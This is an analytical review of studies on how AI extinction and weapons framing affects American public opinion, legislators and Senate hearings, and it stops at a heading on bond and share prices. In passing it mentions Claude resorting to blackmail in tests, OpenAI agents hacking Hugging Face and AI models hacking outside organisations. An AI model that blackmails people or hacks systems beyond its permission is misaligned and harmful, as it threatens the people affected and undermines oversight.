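Researchers began testing weapons framing before ChatGPT existed. In January 2019, the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2019) published a survey of American attitudes to AI by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. The survey's 2,000 participants came through the polling firm YouGov, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that then housed GovAI.

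Everyone in the experiment read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter read nothing more. The rest read one of three messages:

- The nationalist message argued that the United States should spend more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo that compared the rivalry with the competition for nuclear weapons and credited China with a "21st Century Manhattan Project".
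- The war-risks message warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, and that cyber and nuclear weapons might then escalate a conflict. It quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message repeated that warning but replaced Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI might be the worst event in the history of civilisation but could also do good if people managed it properly.

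Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even at some cost to its own advantages. GovAI's *Appendix B* gives the percentages, weighted to represent American adults. The shares who agreed were:

| Message | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 45.9% |
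| War risks | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 51.2% |

GovAI's chapter on the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, reports that the messages had little effect, except that the war-risks message reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%". The share who agreed fell by only about three percentage points, so the 27% is not a percentage-point change. The share who disagreed rose by more, from about 14% to 20%.

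The 27% is probably a proportional fall in the average answer. GovAI scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. Excluding people who said they did not know, the weighted average was about 0.62 with no message and 0.43 with the war-risks message, a fall of about 31%, which is close to the reported 27%. Such a percentage is misleading because it depends on where the scale starts. If GovAI had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.62 and 3.43, a fall of about 5%.

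There are other reasons to be cautious about this effect. The war-risks and common-humanity messages contained the same warning about nuclear escalation, but support for military investment fell only among people who read the war-risks message. Either Musk's quotation made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful remark cancelled the warning, or the result was partly luck. Three messages and two questions also give six comparisons, so even if no message had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm. In another part of the survey, described in *Appendix C*, GovAI corrected for running 13 tests by lowering its threshold from 0.05 to 0.004, and a result with a P value of 0.010 no longer counted as significant.

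The failure of the nationalist message is more informative. The message combined the Manhattan Project, nuclear competition and fear of China, much as the congressional commission did in 2024, but it did not increase support for military spending. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a rise of a few points, though probably not a large one. Even the control group had read about an "AI arms race", so the experiment measured the effect of the extra arguments, not of calling the rivalry an arms race. Americans were also much less familiar with China's AI industry then than they are in 2026.

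Many participants saw no conflict between the two policies. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other, with a correlation of −0.05. GovAI concluded that people who want to warn about an arms race need to explain why military investment might make cooperation harder. If so, frightening people about AI weapons will not by itself lead them to favour one policy over the other.

### Human-like language and alarming content

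Anthropomorphic language, which describes AI as something that thinks, decides or wants, can make AI sound more powerful and more threatening. Critics of AI hype often object to it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues tested whether such language changes readers' opinions.

Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited Americans without a computing background through Prolific. Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers wrote two versions for each technology, using the same facts. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred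 to the mechanisms behind them. The researchers compared how much readers of each version changed their answers.

Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent as well as that it exists. A Bayes factor of ten in favour of no effect means the data were ten times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. When they combined the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control over AI, confidence in safety testing and AI's overall impact on society. The result for the remaining measure, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

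This is better evidence against an effect than an ordinary non-significant result. But it covers only a single sitting, and Hou and colleagues say the wording might have small effects or matter more over time. They also used neutral explanatory articles, so the result doesn't cover Musk's demon or Altman's "magic intelligence in the sky". None of these experiments tested religious framing.

A separate group of 97 people read openly alarming articles on catastrophic AI risks, on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings after leaving Google, and on tests in which Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail. One passage suggested that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards they had a much lower opinion of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor of more than 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37).

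Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its wording. The result for the alarming articles is less secure than it looks from those numbers, because it compares the group's answers before and after reading, without a comparison to people who read something else. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after reading, always in the same order, so some of the change in those answers could come from the questions. The nuclear comparison was one passage among many, and nobody can tell how much it contributed to the result.

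The articles' effect on fear of losing control was inconclusive, although they described AI systems seeking power and drifting from their original goals. With only 97 readers, the experiment may have missed an effect, but it is not proof that alarming articles make people fear an AI takeover.

### From survey answers to politics

In all these experiments, people read something once and answered questions in the same session. A quarter-point shift in opinion may fade within days, or it may grow if people hear the same warning every week for three years, which is closer to how the public has encountered it. Researchers could test both possibilities by sending people repeated messages and asking the same questions months later.

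Many participants had presumably heard the extinction warnings of spring 2023 before Hoes and Gilardi began their experiments in February 2024. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, and could miss an effect that the warnings had already had on everyone, including the control group. Bingaman and colleagues found no clear effect in March 2020 either, when participants had heard much less about extinction from AI. But their message was a single sentence, so their result is only a rough check on whether earlier exposure hid an effect in the later experiments.

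Paid online volunteers also differ from the public. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 61% of participants were under 40 and Democrats greatly outnumbered Republicans. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the effect on the people who took part, but others might respond differently. An older Republican who rarely uses a chatbot, for example, might find an extinction headline more frightening or dismiss it as another Silicon Valley scare. GovAI's weighted survey and Bingaman and colleagues' nationally representative sample better reflect Americans as a whole.

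The largest gap is between holding an opinion and putting pressure on a government. A participant can move from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" without writing to a senator, giving money or changing their vote. Signing a petition is a small step beyond holding an opinion, which is another reason why Hoes and Gilardi's petition data deserve attention. Officials can also respond to warnings when the public does not, because they may hear them directly from executives and researchers. Experiments on the public cannot detect that influence. None of these experiments asked participants to invest money, so they provide no evidence on whether frightening claims raise the value of AI companies.

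## Message tests, opinion polls and search data

Campaigners and pollsters usually study opinions about AI without a randomised experiment. In a message test, people compare several messages and pick the ones they find most persuasive. This shows which messages they prefer, but not how any of them would change a reader's mind. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down to show which lines they like as they listen to a script. In a before-and-after survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after an event, while in repeated polls they ask a new sample each time. Both methods can detect a change in opinion, but without a comparison group they cannot show what caused it.

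### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which warnings about AI would get Americans to act. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people online using 18 short messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

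In this technique, called maximum difference scaling, a message scores well if people pick it as best more often than as worst. If a message appeared 100 times and people chose it as best 40 times and as worst 15 times, a simple score would be (40 − 15) / 100 = 0.25. A score of zero would mean people chose it as best and worst equally often. The method forces people to choose between messages, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants could rate every danger nine out of ten. But the scores are only relative, so one theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would prompt people to contact their representatives.

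Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message can change a theme's average substantially. A single line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

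Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about jobs did well because high living costs make unemployment feel close. Messages about children appealed to both parties, and people in focus groups repeatedly mentioned two teenagers whose suicides had been linked to chatbots in the news. Focus group participants also cared about losing their work, but they often thought retraining was their own responsibility and rarely saw job loss as a political matter, so someone who picks a message about jobs in a survey may still not sign a petition.

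Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper's stated aim is to mobilise the public. The authors take the risk of extinction seriously and write that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see such warnings fail. However, Seismic had already identified jobs and children as promising themes in a survey of five countries that June, so the message test checked a strategy that the foundation already favoured.

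### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction don't mobilise people:

- People avoid reminders of their own death and cling to their existing beliefs when they meet one.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic.
- People engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

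The message test measured none of these things. Trippenbach and colleagues took the ideas from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI. Their results fit the third reason better than the first. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably remind people of death too, yet they did better than messages about extinction. The researchers also consider *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They argue that it worked because viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This is plausible, but it suggests that people can face the prospect of mass death when it seems real.

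The paper's other evidence comes from Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" were never common. They peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, and an international summit on AI safety that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after news of a 16-year-old's death.

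The timing suggests that news of that death, rather than a warning about extinction, made people look up regulation. But Google Trends shows searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so one very popular term can make the others look negligible. Someone worried about extinction might also search for the name of the person who gave the warning. The data end a year before Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so they cannot show whether the public reacted differently to the resignation.

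### Executives and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first-round script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

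For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The new script worked with men and women of both ideologies, and people who had dismissed the future dangers as speculation now found them plausible.

Participants were not randomly assigned to the scripts, which differed in more than the incident. The second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the much higher-scoring claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes, or differences between the groups, could have contributed to the improvement. Its size is unknown because the summary gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores.

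It is still plausible that executives are weak messengers, because few Americans trust them. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If executives hope to frighten the public into supporting rules that suit them, this distrust makes it difficult, though investors may trust them more.

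In the first round of focus groups, participants backed six regulatory proposals, including government testing of AI models and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. Engagious also tested an optimistic script against safety rules and found its arguments weak, though a well-funded industry campaign might produce a better script.

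### A Harvard audience and a group of experts

A longer, more detailed argument may have more effect than a slogan. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, which lasted about an hour. Soares gave a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin then raised questions and counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys with answers that could be matched.

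Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if nobody did much to impede the companies developing it. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this makes the change look larger than it was, because people could only choose between broad ranges. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

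Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Some of the increase may reflect politeness or social pressure, although the survey was anonymous. No comparison group attended a different talk. The audience was also far from typical. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5%.

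Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in AI and ran a small randomised experiment. Participants read a summary of AI's dangers by Stuart Russell, an essay on technological risk by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, they rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

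Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to conclude that the readings had any effect. Field suggests that experts have settled views of AI, either as a tool people can control or as an agent they cannot, and that a short text rarely changes those views. The experiment may also have been too small, since only 87 people, about 22 per reading, reached the final third of the survey. It could easily have missed a shift of half a point on the five-point scale. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

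### How many people fear extinction

Polls differ widely on how many Americans think AI is likely to wipe out humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of adults in an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. But in a poll for the magazine *The Argument*, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), only 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely.

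In mid-September 2026, days after Coxon's warning, the polling firm Public First surveyed Americans for Politico. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave the headline figure. The breakdown comes from Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article by a Russian state news agency. It reports that 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain and 46% saw a large or moderate risk, which together make 63%. The main results differ as follows:

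| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov | March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| *The Argument* | May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
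| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Question wording explains much of the spread. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might call that a moderate risk and be very concerned about it, but still think extinction unlikely. That person would be counted in the 63% and the 73% but not the 27%. The difference between June's 27% and September's 73% therefore does not show that fear almost tripled.

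The gap between the Yahoo News and *Argument* polls is harder to explain, since both counted people who thought disaster likely. "Destroy humanity" is vaguer than "extinct", because AI could destroy humanity figuratively by ruining human relationships. *The Argument* also polled registered voters instead of all adults. Neither difference obviously accounts for 26 points. Growing concern over time doesn't explain the gap either, because the higher figure came first.

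The 2023 statement put AI alongside nuclear war, but Americans have not always done so. In an older YouGov poll, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 44% thought the same of AI.

### Before and after September 2026

Testing whether the warnings of September 2026 changed opinion requires polls that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the warnings. Such data are scarce. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI cover only one point in time.

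The best available comparison found no increase in pessimism after the warnings. In March 2026, well before the warnings, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). That was up 11 points from April 2025. At the end of September the figure was 53%. But the question was about daily life, and a person could become more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm from a chatbot at work.

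Polls that do mention the end of humanity show concern rising over a longer period among liberals but not conservatives. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in recent polling, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through three years of warnings, so the warnings alone cannot explain the difference. Liberals may have found them more convincing, as they did in the first round of dial tests, or may have reacted to President Trump's support for the industry.

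YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide. Between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Worry was also growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. These increases could have begun before September, since Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) had already found increasing worry among young Americans in June.

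Fear about jobs has grown too. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. A general rise in concern about AI may therefore come as much from fear of losing jobs as from talk of extinction.

### Importance and support for rules

Few people who expect extinction treat AI as a leading political issue. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Jain's title says they "don't care", which goes too far, since people can care about an issue they rank third or fourth. But politicians have less reason to act on a fear that decides few votes. The poll took place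 in early summer, so it cannot show whether AI became more important to voters in September.

Support for regulation is much broader. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% of adults surveyed in February and March 2026, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The autumn's warnings came too late to have created that majority, though earlier ones may have contributed to it. At the end of September, 86% of respondents told Quinnipiac they supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.

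*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar views from a 24–28 September poll of 2,140 adults. Some 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten thought keeping it under human control should be a high priority in the government's approach to AI. The question did not measure how important people considered AI compared with other issues.

Support for stopping development depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, 64% wanted an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, they favoured a pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose stopping development until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who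 accept a pause would probably choose something milder if a poll offered it.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered. The institute campaigns on AI policy and wrote the options, but Quinnipiac's result suggests that the support is not just a product of the institute's poll.

Rivalry with China complicates this support. In Politico's poll, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would accept the risk to stay ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans, but only 34% of Democrats, thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. Conservatives in the dial tests worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, and Trippenbach and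 colleagues' messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about weapons may therefore appeal to conservatives who are unmoved by warnings of extinction, but these conservatives might respond by supporting export controls or a faster race instead of limits on American companies.

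## Studies of legislators and their hearings

A warning could lead to a new law without changing public opinion, because legislators often hear it directly from campaigners, and their staff read reports that most voters never see. Unlike survey participants, legislators also have to think about party leaders, donors and the next election. Public alarm may therefore affect them much less than a single private briefing.

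Two British debates show how a campaign's message can reach a parliament. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, quoted the 2023 extinction statement in the House of Lords and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its help with the speech, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). A month earlier, the MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety thanked two people from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, as Westminster Brief records. But politicians who accept help from these groups probably agreed with them already, so researchers need to choose at random who receives a message to find out whether it changes what politicians do.

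### An experiment on 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran an experiment on US state legislators. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six emails. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they stressed AI's economic and geopolitical importance or its social and ethical effects. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

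Each email also invited the office to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, registered for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the control emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. In a later article for the London School of Economics, they gave the figure for stories as 30%. They concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, but not better.

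These are relative increases, and neither the paper's abstract nor the later article gives the share of control offices that engaged. If 5% did, a 34% rise would add only 1.7 percentage points. If 20% did, it would add 6.8 points. A low share seems more likely, since only about 2% of state legislators answered a survey the same researchers emailed them that December, although answering a survey takes more effort than clicking a link.

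State legislators of both parties engaged as much with the emails about ethics as with those about the economy. This is some evidence that they were as interested in immediate harms as in international competition. But the experiment didn't test existential framing, and it took place a year before ChatGPT's release. The story about China was the closest to weapons framing, though competition with China is a much milder theme than a comparison with nuclear arms.

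Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more than others. If inexperience makes legislators more receptive, similar emails might have less effect now that most legislators have heard a great deal about AI. Clicks also measure interest rather than agreement, since an aide might open a story about facial recognition to prepare arguments against regulating it.

### Does Congress follow the public?

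Another way to study influence is to see who raises a subject first. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation, ethics (including bias, human rights and safety) and competition with other countries. A tweet could fit more than one frame.

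Schiff then estimated how much more Congress tweeted in weeks when the public tweeted unusually often, meaning one standard deviation above normal:

| Subject | Extra congressional tweets per week | Rise above Schiff's baseline | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

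Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. The conclusion about ethics is the least secure because Congress posted only 413 tweets with an ethics frame in three years. The 13% rise could be a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

A model like this tests whether the amount the public tweets helps predict the amount Congress tweets, beyond what Congress's own past tweeting predicts. The estimates in the table compare tweets from the same week, so they don't show who tweeted first. Schiff also ran a second kind of model, which uses the previous two weeks to predict the next one. In that model, public attention to AI again came before congressional attention, and it explained about 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention.

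Even then, the public could tweet first without influencing Congress. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, thousands of people might tweet about it that evening and a senator the following week, after staff have drafted a statement. The crash could have caused both reactions. Schiff warns that the models leave out such events and cannot safely support causal conclusions. The results would have been more decisive if Congress had consistently tweeted first, since it would then have been hard to argue that the public was leading.

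The share of Congress's AI tweets about ethics rose from almost none to about half over the three years, and the share about competition rose to about a quarter. Among members of the public using the hashtag #AI, the share about ethics grew only from 5–6% to 8%. Members of Congress therefore probably picked up these frames from sources other than the public, such as experts, campaigners, companies or one another. However, people who use the hashtag are an unrepresentative sample of the public, and many of them may work in technology.

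Adopting a frame doesn't commit a legislator to a policy. Schiff found in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* that broad statements about ethics in US policy documents often did not lead to specific proposals.

### Six Senate hearings

At a hearing, company leaders can speak to legislators in person. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines into themes and labelled each witness by background:

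| Background | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Leach exaggerates in writing that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Industry has a majority only if it includes people such as Yoshua Bengio, a professor who had called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Leach also counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, although the paper itself lists 21. But in the first three hearings, which dealt with general rules for AI, five of the nine witnesses came from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft.

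Three ideas recurred in the testimony and in senators' remarks. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, and Stuart Russell, an academic, estimated the cash value of human-level general AI at no less than $14 quadrillion. The second was that nobody can stop AI, which William Dally of Nvidia called a genie "already out of the bottle". The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies promote American values and must stay ahead of China.

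Existential risk was not one of Leach's three themes, although Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Russell all testified. This is weak evidence against the idea that companies used the hearings mainly to frighten senators, because Leach did not count how often each theme came up and was looking for ideas that industry promoted and senators adopted. The hearings did include warnings, such as Altman's statement that one of his worst fears was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

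Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But when he discussed experts' calls for a pause, he said, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI development to a gold rush. He took the danger seriously but dismissed a pause, the most direct remedy, because he believed nobody could stop the race.

The industry witnesses mostly favoured limited rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI, not of the technology itself. Altman said new laws should not stop innovation by small companies, researchers and open-source projects. Rijul Gupta, who runs the start-up DeepMedia, agreed that "something needs to be done" but warned against copying China's state-driven approach. Leach sees this as an effort to protect the industry. Yet Altman had also asked the subcommittee for a new regulator,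 so he does not seem to have wanted the industry left alone.

The paper's evidence that senators adopted the industry's ideas is mixed. Blumenthal mentioned curing cancer one hearing after Altman did, and left out Altman's admission that current systems could not do it. But Senator Cory Booker used the clichéd image of the genie at the first hearing and Dally used it at the third, so Booker cannot have learned it from Dally's testimony.

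Leach's study also has no comparison group. Senators might have said the same things without hearing from any company, and they choose whom to invite. The fourth hearing, on journalism, had no witness from an AI company, so Leach could have compared senators' remarks there with those at the other hearings, although the different subject would have made this a rough test. Leach openly takes a critical position and expects AI never to live up to the industry's promises, which helps explain why the paper calls senators' hopes misunderstandings without examining whether any of them were reasonable.

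### What officials believe

Few officials answer surveys about AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a December 2021 survey of state legislators. Of the 7,355 invited, only 129 took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Among these respondents, 73% said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans).

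The parties disagreed more about what to do. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and 65% said the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed their benefits, compared with 29% of Republicans. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so chance could easily explain the six-point difference in concern but not the 36-point difference over weapons. A Republican legislator who hears that AI is a powerful weapon may therefore see that as a reason to fund it.

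Jacobson and colleagues also studied how state legislators argued about particular bills. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican sponsored a bill to regulate software that assesses whether defendants should stay in jail before trial. When opponents denied that the software was racially biased, the sponsor stressed the public's right to see how it worked, and the bill passed unanimously. The new framing may have helped, but the sponsor had also weakened the bill by dropping a requirement to show that the software was free of bias.

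A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, was central to drafting the Idaho bill. Concern about AI can therefore benefit companies that AI would put out of business, as well as those that build it.

Local US officials became more supportive of AI regulation after ChatGPT's release. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

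Warnings may have contributed to these changes, but so may ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed it. The extinction statement came out on 30 May, while the second survey was under way. Comparing officials who answered before and after that date would roughly test the statement's effect, if enough people answered in each period.

Many of these officials may be open to persuasion, since 52% did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Hatz and colleagues, like Jacobson and colleagues, found that the parties agreed more about AI's effects than about policy. The parties may therefore not support the same law even if both are convinced that AI is dangerous.

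### Counting existential language

Individual examples of existential framing are easy to find. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that at a House hearing, the Democrat Jill Tokuda called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". The Republican Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members. Johnson could see how his colleagues reacted, but their fear may have faded long before they voted on anything.

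*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attempts a rough survey of every member of Congress, which can show more about how common such language is than a few striking quotations can. The author used one language model to search for each member's public statements on AI, and another to score how seriously the member took AGI and how worried they were about existential risk. Few members had said anything that took AGI seriously, and those who had were not concentrated on the left or the right. The author calls such summaries subjective and noisy. With only one score per member on each measure, the survey also cannot show whether this language became more common after a particular warning.

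To study how this rhetoric affects legislators, researchers would need to classify dated speeches. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) describes using a language model to classify individual sentences from parliamentary speeches on AI by whether their wording promotes a particular view. Researchers could adapt this method to look for existential and weapons framing.

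Studies of legislators' rhetoric would have to define their categories carefully. For example, a search for speeches mentioning both AI and "nuclear" would also find those about power stations for data centres. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, which describes research on British speeches from 2015 to 2022, explains that such work involves many decisions about filtering and cut-offs, and that some techniques prove useless.

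### The missing experiment

In September 2026, unnamed sources said Jacob Coxon's extinction warning had largely motivated a planned Senate safety bill, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, instead based its letter requesting hearings on incidents in which AI models had hacked outside organisations. Legislators heard about the warning and the incidents at about the same time, so it is difficult to tell which influenced them more.

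A new version of Schiff and Schiff's experiment could measure the effect of each type of warning separately. A think tank would send each state legislative office one of four accurate emails, chosen at random and similar in length. One would discuss extinction, one would compare AI with nuclear arms, one would describe immediate harms such as fraud and biased hiring, and the control would describe only the think tank. Researchers would record clicks and meeting requests, then check public records for the bills members sponsored and the votes they cast over the following year.

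A second email could test the distraction hypothesis by inviting every office, a month later, to the same briefing on biased hiring software. If offices that had read about extinction accepted less often than the control group, that would be evidence of distraction, while a higher acceptance rate would suggest that worry about one danger increases interest in others. The researchers could also vary the sender. They could offer briefings on licences, export controls and research subsidies to see whether the nuclear comparison makes legislators want to restrain AI or to win a race.

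The experiment might still miss a real effect. Each of the four groups would have about 1,825 offices. If 10% of control offices engaged, a 34% rise like the one Schiff and Schiff found would be statistically significant about nine times in ten. That would fall to about six times in ten if only 5% engaged. Differences between two alarming messages would probably be smaller and harder to detect.

Legislators also talk to one another. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he met with about 75 members of a Southern state legislature to brief them on real bills, and randomly assigned which information each received. Such work suggests that lawmakers take cues from better-informed colleagues. An email about extinction could therefore influence members who had received the control email, which would make its measured effect too small. Sending the same message to every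 legislator in a state would reduce this problem, but would leave only 50 states to compare. Congress would be even harder to study this way, because a few leaders decide which bills reach a vote, and random assignment cannot balance out the differences among so few people.

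## What bond and share prices reveal

Investors who hear a frightening claim about AI can buy or sell within seconds, and if enough of them do the same, prices move. Bond and share prices are therefore evidence of how people invest after hearing news, which none of the experiments on voters and legislators measured. However, it is hard to work out which piece of news moved a price.

### Reading a price move

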